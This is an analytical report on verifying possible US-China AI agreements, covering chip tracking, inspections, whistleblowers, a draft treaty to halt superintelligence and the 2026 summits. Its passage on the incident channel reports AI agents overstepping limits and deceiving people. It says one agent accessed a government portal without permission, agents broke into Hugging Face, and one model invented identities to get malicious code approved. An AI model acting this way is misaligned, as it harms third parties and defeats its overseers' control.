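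Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors.

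A closed political system makes this problem worse. Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. In one, a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces, and private companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the first country learn little that wasn't already public, but in the second they might discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent in the army, which the government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners.

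For AI, the contrast is less sharp. Companies such as Alibaba run large data centres in China too, which should make inspections there less threatening than visits to a military base. But a Chinese cloud company may also work for the police or the army, so Beijing would worry most about exposure. American secrets are mostly commercial and easy to leak. A training method that took years to find may fit on one page, and an inspector who read it would remember it, so Washington would worry most about losing its lead.

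Domestic politics can make agreement easier. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or during unrest can lead rivals to sign agreements. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a chance on intensive monitoring.

### How good detection has to be

Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 30 to a government, successful cheating is worth 100, and getting caught is worth −50. If *p* is the chance that cheating succeeds, then cheating is worth

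100*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

This is more than 30 only if *p* is above about 53%. Monitoring that catches 47% of attempts would therefore be enough to deter this government. Changing one value at a time gives different thresholds:

| Assumption | Cheating pays if its chance of success is above | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 53% | 47% |
| Keeping the agreement is worth 60 | 73% | 27% |
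| Getting caught is worth −100 | 65% | 35% |
| Successful cheating is worth 300 | 23% | 77% |

Larger shared benefits make an agreement easier to enforce because a side that cheats has more to lose. But if AI could give one side a decisive advantage, monitoring would have to be much better.

Better detection lowers the chance that cheating succeeds but leaves the threshold unchanged. If one method catches 30% of attempts, cheating succeeds 70% of the time and has an expected value of 55, so the government does better by cheating. If a second, independent method also catches 30%, the chance of success falls to 49% and the expected value to 23.5, so the government does better by complying. Several mediocre methods can therefore be enough to deter cheating, as long as no single trick defeats them all.

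Detection also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. With the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, a 32% chance of detecting the cheating within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower.

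But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a side that cheated later could catch up faster. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, and monitoring that had a 32% chance of catching it at the start would have only about a 17% chance. Stronger monitoring costs more, and after about 19 months it would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two sides. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. The AI Futures Project, whose plan Gan examines, wants a five-year pause. In this model, limits on making new chips would help, since growth in compute shortens the time to respond.

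Deterring cheating is also much easier than ruling it out. At Gan's 32% detection rate, a government that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either side in the model would accept. Neither Gan's model nor Coe and Vaynman's accounts for false alarms. If monitors had a 1% chance of making a false accusation each month, the chance of at least one during a five-year pause would be about 45%.

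### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. This would catch diversions of new chips but miss chips that buyers already have. It would also require access to Chinese factories, which matter more as China makes more of its own chips.

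There is no international chip register yet, but public records already reveal a lot about who owns the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

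Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

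Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from an office but not from a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. The method also requires the power company's cooperation, which in China means the government's. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

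A hidden site of 10,000 chips couldn't keep up in an open race, but it could overtake rivals who had really stopped. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, then in about six weeks the site could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Qwen3-Max. Matching the computation used for Grok 4 would take about four years.

Inspections can confirm what a declared data centre contains. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments agreed. These inspections would miss undeclared sites, and a count of chips doesn't show what they are computing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The Chemical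 Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, and the inspected state can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

Nuclear inspections are an imperfect model for verifying an AI agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with records of nuclear material, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Inspectors can swab walls for particles from nuclear work, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical residue.

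Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds can't have come from more than 750 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Even an authentic reply doesn't show what the chip is doing.

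Location verification is the method closest to wide use, because Washington wants to use it to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check where exported chips are, though periodic audits could be enough. In November the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for its annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association has called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would make certain foreign cloud providers verify where its chips are.

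A treaty would also require China to trust a tracking system in American chips and the United States to trust one in Huawei chips.

### Checking what a training run did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could check whether a developer has described its work truthfully. The developer would declare its code and data and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run and see whether they got the same results. They would have to do this in a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, and no such facility exists.

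Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 are left unverified, enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. Over two months, even this small gap would be just enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Some checks would reveal less about a developer's work. Engineers could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the data centre but only minor changes to existing technology.

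Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to monitor chips:

- **Security features inside the chips.** Chips could keep protected logs of their work. This could give the most complete picture, but each side would have to trust the other's suppliers, and insecure older chips might need replacing.
- **Devices that read the traffic between chips.** Inspectors could compare the data with the work the developer declared. Some versions would fit existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware.
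- **Power meters and other sensors.** These would show roughly how much computing a site had done, which inspectors could compare with the declared total. A developer might be able to design code that fooled the test.

None of the three is ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until engineers have built real versions and tested them against attacks. All three also miss chips in places the inspectors don't know about.

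A developer could evade an agreement to test models before release by submitting one model for testing and releasing another. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed environment that neither side can read, which could help prove that the two models are the same. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Even if the test were perfectly secure, it would reveal little about the model if its questions were poor.

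### People who know

The methods that need no new technology rely on people. Employees could report a secret project, inspectors could interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could recruit spies or intercept messages. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding secret projects (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). An agreement could pay informants and offer asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

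Whistleblowing works better when more people know about a project and feel safe reporting it. If a secret project has 500 employees, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%. The real figure in a closed state may be much lower, as the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating, and Washington would have to use spies and satellites to detect what Chinese whistleblowers didn't report.

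Automation weakens this method in both countries. If AI did most of the research and the project needed only 50 people, even the braver employees would have a 22% chance of exposing it within a year. Scher notes that secret AI research today needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do the research.

### Agreements that need little checking and agreements that need a lot

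The two governments don't have to solve all these problems before they agree on anything.

| Agreement | What each side would need to check | How well it could check now |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting incidents | Whether the other side reports promptly and truthfully | Poorly, but silence brings little military advantage |
| Shared safety research | Whether the results are sound and contain no hidden flaws | Fairly well, since both sides can examine the work |
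| A ban on named uses | What software the other side's army and agencies run | Poorly |
| A halt to superintelligence | Large groups of chips, what they compute, and research | Large sites fairly well; small sites and research poorly |

An incident channel needs the least checking. Washington and Beijing announced one in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

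Shared safety research carries several risks. Some safety work also makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them more useful as well as safer. Joint work can also reveal secrets, help one side more than the other, or let a rival plant a flaw. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas by these risks. They think verification methods and shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are safer. Shared software and computing facilities are harder, because either side could use them to build stronger models. Joint testing is also harder, because a test for biological weapons skills may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

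Verification is an especially good subject for joint research, because neither government will trust equipment that only the other has designed. A rival could still hide a back door in a joint design, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a flaw. Some of this research has begun outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American, Chinese and other scholars, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

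A ban on specific uses of AI is easy to write but very hard to verify. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems, and even if it could, an engineer could change the software after the inspection. The promise is believable mainly because both leaders have their own reasons to keep it. A ban on something one side badly wanted to do would need some other basis for trust.

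### The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A halt would need the most checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of a possible treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

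The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is very low compared with recent models. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the ceiling, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 500 times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones at anything like today's scale.

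Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small group that hid that many would pose little danger by itself. But no known method could find every cluster of chips slightly larger than that. The coalition would press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary, and would disrupt any project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

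Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, delay useful AI, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and they propose reaching the treaty in stages. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a race with at least a 10% chance of extinction. The treaty looks much worse to someone who puts that chance at 1%, or who fears China and the United States jointly policing computing more than they do.

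### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

Chip limits would become less effective as algorithms improved. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow more dangerous models each year. If the computing needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years.

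To address this, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or cheating harder to detect. Scher informally estimates that such a ban would cut the worldwide research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law. By Cotra's formula, if researchers' work and the compute for experiments both fell to 10%, progress would slow tenfold and the four years would become about 42. If researchers' work fell to 10% but secret projects kept enough compute for their experiments, the four years would become about 13.

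Research is harder to police than training. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody can reliably find a group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would still need a large cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors reviewing the training code could spot an unfamiliar method.

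Governments could also keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the limit falls, the search for hidden data centres fails first. Inspectors can still track new chips from the factory and monitor the ones they know about, but a site with 1,000 chips looks like any other building, even if that is enough for dangerous training. The best time to register the world's chips is therefore while dangerous training still needs a lot of them.

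Enforcing a research ban would also differ between the United States and China. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression. American courts might strike down some of these measures. Beijing could impose them easily, but other countries would have trouble telling whether it was using them to stop dangerous research or to silence scientists.

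## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with long interruptions. They have promised to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep nuclear decisions under human control. They haven't agreed to any limit on AI's capabilities.

### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit Britain hosted in November 2023, was the first text on frontier AI that both governments signed. According to China Daily, 28 countries signed it. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm, whether intended or not, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration was not binding, but it led to a regular scientific report under Bengio, with more than 100 contributing experts, some of whom China nominated or supported.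 The political agreement had ended by February 2025, when China signed the closing statement of the next summit in the series to be held in Paris, and the United States and Britain refused.

In May 2024 officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI. China treated the talks as one of several ways to steady the relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans, who sent a team from the National Security Council and the State Department, were more interested in specific risks. They complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and didn't hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years.

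In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries. The promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. If an AI warning system showed missiles ten minutes away, a president would still make the decision but might base it on a software error. Biden left office two months later, and no joint work on nuclear command systems followed.

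In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, counts the Lima promise as encouraging. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, who warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". China did make these statements, though the institute wants a treaty and is looking for good signs. But they came before Chinese models were close to the frontier, when China would have given up less by holding back.

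### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the AI models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, acknowledged that earlier talks had failed. It argued that these new abilities made another attempt worthwhile, because China would soon have similar models and a model from either country could cause a catastrophe anywhere.

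Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Its spokesman gave no date or agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* suggested that the talks could lead to something more substantial. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and expected the rivalry to continue unchanged.

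Over the summer, some Chinese commentators still suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected the United States to impose more controls whatever the talks produced, and it did so in November.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The dialogue finally began in New York in September 2026, days before Xi's state visit. It was led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who were also negotiating over trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the Chinese side called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Using the trade negotiators helps because they have regular access to both presidents, but it also makes it easy for either side to withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain leverage over tariffs.

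Trump seemed to rule out an agreement on the morning of the summit. He posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. But Bessent had by then proposed a guardrail to China, a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

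Each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua released *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
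| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

The two accounts match closely, which is reassuring because governments often describe the same meeting differently. The difference over the name could still cause trouble. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", including basic chatbots, while researchers use the word only for systems far beyond human ability. If negotiators try to draft a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense, they will need another word for it, because the White House uses this one for all AI.

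Neither account defines "incident." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

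Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security, and three incidents from last summer show why the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both cases. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where many Chinese developers publish their models. Washington could have kept quiet about all three under a narrow reading, because none was an attack on the United States or China. If the proposal were read broadly, it would have had to report them all, and Beijing would have learned something from each report about what unreleased American models can do and how they get past their restrictions.

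A government also can't share information about incidents it doesn't know about. American reporting rules are patchy, and Chinese companies may be reluctant to report incidents to Beijing. If, for illustration, companies told their government about 70% of serious incidents, the government considered half of those worth reporting to the other side, and 80% of its reports arrived in time, the other side would get a useful warning for 28% of serious incidents. That is much better than nothing, but most of the improvement would have to come from domestic reporting rules, which the two governments could tighten without negotiating.

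Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI in global competition makes drastic joint action very difficult.

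Warnings about AI had met a similar response in both countries that month. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help America win.

### Shenzhen and the missing November meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next summit to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because testing is a technical subject on which both sides have something to learn. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

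Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they agreed on AI came out of the meeting.

- **Trump** said that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum" instead of "joint". On the same day he rejected global regulation of AI, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) puts it.
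- **The Chinese government** reported that Xi had called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian version of its summary, this is Xi's own view of what the two countries should do, not something they had agreed.
- **Bessent** told the television channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

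Bessent's account may well be accurate, since it fits the Lima promise and Xi's remarks, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

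The first version would apply every time a drone picked a target. Under the third, a general could approve a campaign and then leave every strike to machines. Even the first might not change much, because a human can be involved without having time to think. In the first days of the war with Iran, American forces struck a target about every three minutes. The analysts who checked Lavender's targets for the Israeli army reportedly took only seconds over each one. To change how armies fight, a promise would have to specify what the human must check and how long the check should take. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

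It's unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and both governments could count that as the dialogue. But by early December, neither seems to have announced a separate session or named the people who will run the incident channel. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan may cover AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

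### What the two governments did in the same months

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China. The new rules also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, closing the gap that Anthropic had complained about in May. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that China was ordering few of them. He also said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington also strengthened its ban on Chinese companies. Xi had wanted looser chip controls from the September summit, but two months later he had a dialogue and stricter controls.

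He still went ahead with the meeting and repeated his call for human control of AI. This is some evidence against Ding's worry that chip controls will make cooperation harder, though only for the least demanding kind of cooperation. Nobody has yet asked the much harder question of whether China would let inspectors into its data centres while under sanctions.

The Chinese army's reported purchase of DeepSeek models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggest that both militaries are giving AI more to do. Human review takes time, so a military that lets its machines choose targets without waiting for it will often shoot first. Either side would have a strong military reason to stop waiting if it came to believe that the other had stopped, although Bessent insisted that the Shenzhen promise had "nothing to do with competition".

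In September the armed forces also promised to conclude a more conventional agreement, a memorandum on crisis communication, as soon as possible. Officers in a crisis over Taiwan might find it more useful than the AI channel, because an AI failure could look exactly like an attack and they would be the ones who had to tell the difference.

### How states vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed its early resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so recorded votes on other resolutions are a better guide to which countries disagree.

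| Date | Subject | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | For | Abstained |
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development | No vote | Sponsor | Joined the consensus |
| July 2024 | Help for countries building up AI | No vote | Joined the consensus | Sponsor |
| August 2025 | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | No vote | Did not block it | Joined the consensus |
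| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons (committee vote) | More than 150 for | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117 for, 2 against | Against | For |

In 2023 the votes only loosely resembled a contest between democracies and autocracies. V-Dem classes all four countries that opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia) as autocracies, but dozens of other autocracies supported it. By 2025 the resemblance had gone, and the United States voted with Russia against a similar resolution. That autumn it also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, a year after its president had made the Lima promise.

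In February 2026 only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the members of the scientific panel. Both are democracies by V-Dem's measure, and America's European allies voted with China and Russia. A government's stake in the technology seems to explain these votes better than its political system. States that build advanced weapons are wary of limits on them, and the United States now objects to almost any UN role in AI.

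China gains from this without giving much up, because it can vote for panels and dialogues that have no power over its companies and let the United States take the blame for obstruction. Its abstentions on weapons suggest that it is more cautious when a resolution affects its military. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the UN's forum, the Global Dialogue, as advancing while the two powers moved apart. The forum's two chairs are from Estonia and El Salvador (United Nations, 2026). V-Dem classes Estonia as a democracy and El Salvador as an autocracy.

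The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and finally a global system of alerts. The United States and China have started with alerts, the last step in his proposal. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety must not become a reason to deny countries technology. Xi had made a similar argument in July.

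### Written, specific, checked and costly to break

Rivals can rely more on a promise if it is in writing, its terms are clear enough for both sides to recognise a breach, breaches can be detected, and the side responsible faces consequences. The agreements so far do badly on all of these except the first.

| Agreement | Written? | Specific? | Checked? | Costly to break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, in a joint text | No | No | No |
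| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, in separate summaries | Partly; covers only the decision to use them | No | A little |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Yes, in separate summaries | Only the date | Yes; each side knows whether the other came | A little |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in separate summaries | No; "incident" has no definition | Only if news of an incident gets out | A little |
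| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | No; three versions | No | No |

It would be easier to check whether the United States was reporting through the incident channel than whether China was. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was in the news within weeks, so China would soon notice if the United States had failed to report something similar. The United States would have much more trouble noticing an unreported incident in China, as it did with the Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. China may therefore see little reason to use the channel first, and the United States may come to suspect China of hiding incidents when there have been none.

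The political penalty that Fearon described for breaking a promise depends on an audience that knows about the promise. Hardly anyone could hold Trump or Xi to a statement that only Bessent has made. The nuclear promise is slightly stronger in this respect, because both governments published it.

### Hotlines and treaties

Optimists about cooperation can point to the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, a teletype link. That agreement limited no weapons, but they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they signed the first limits on missiles and missile defences. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University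 makes a related case for AI, arguing for practical cooperation alongside competition. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought that September's working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit had produced no breakthrough.

The hotline came before the treaties but may not have led to them, because fear after the Cuban missile crisis could have produced both. Nearly nine years also passed between the hotline and the missile limits, and the Soviet arsenal more than tripled in that time. Nine years is a very long time in AI, given that GPT-1 is less than nine years old.

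China's record with hotlines is also discouraging. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Chinese strategists have long worried that such channels make American forces feel safe enough to take more risks near China's coast. That worry applies less to AI accidents, which neither side wants, but a hotline for them would still fail if either side declined to answer.

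The talks probably did not take the place of limits on AI, since Trump had rejected guardrails before they began and Beijing had shown no interest in slowing down. Some sceptics suspect otherwise. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement to exchange views let both presidents show that they had responded. The sceptics' better argument is that even harmless talks could take up 2027 while AI speeds up its own development.

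The 1971 agreement suggests an easy test of who is right. It named the specific events that required a warning: an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a detonation, and signs of interference with early-warning systems. American and Chinese officials could quickly write a similar list for AI without first settling anything about chips or Taiwan. It could start with a model that copies itself outside its developer's control or breaks into another country's systems. If they still have no list after Miami and another round or two of talks, it will be hard to believe that they are on their way to a treaty.
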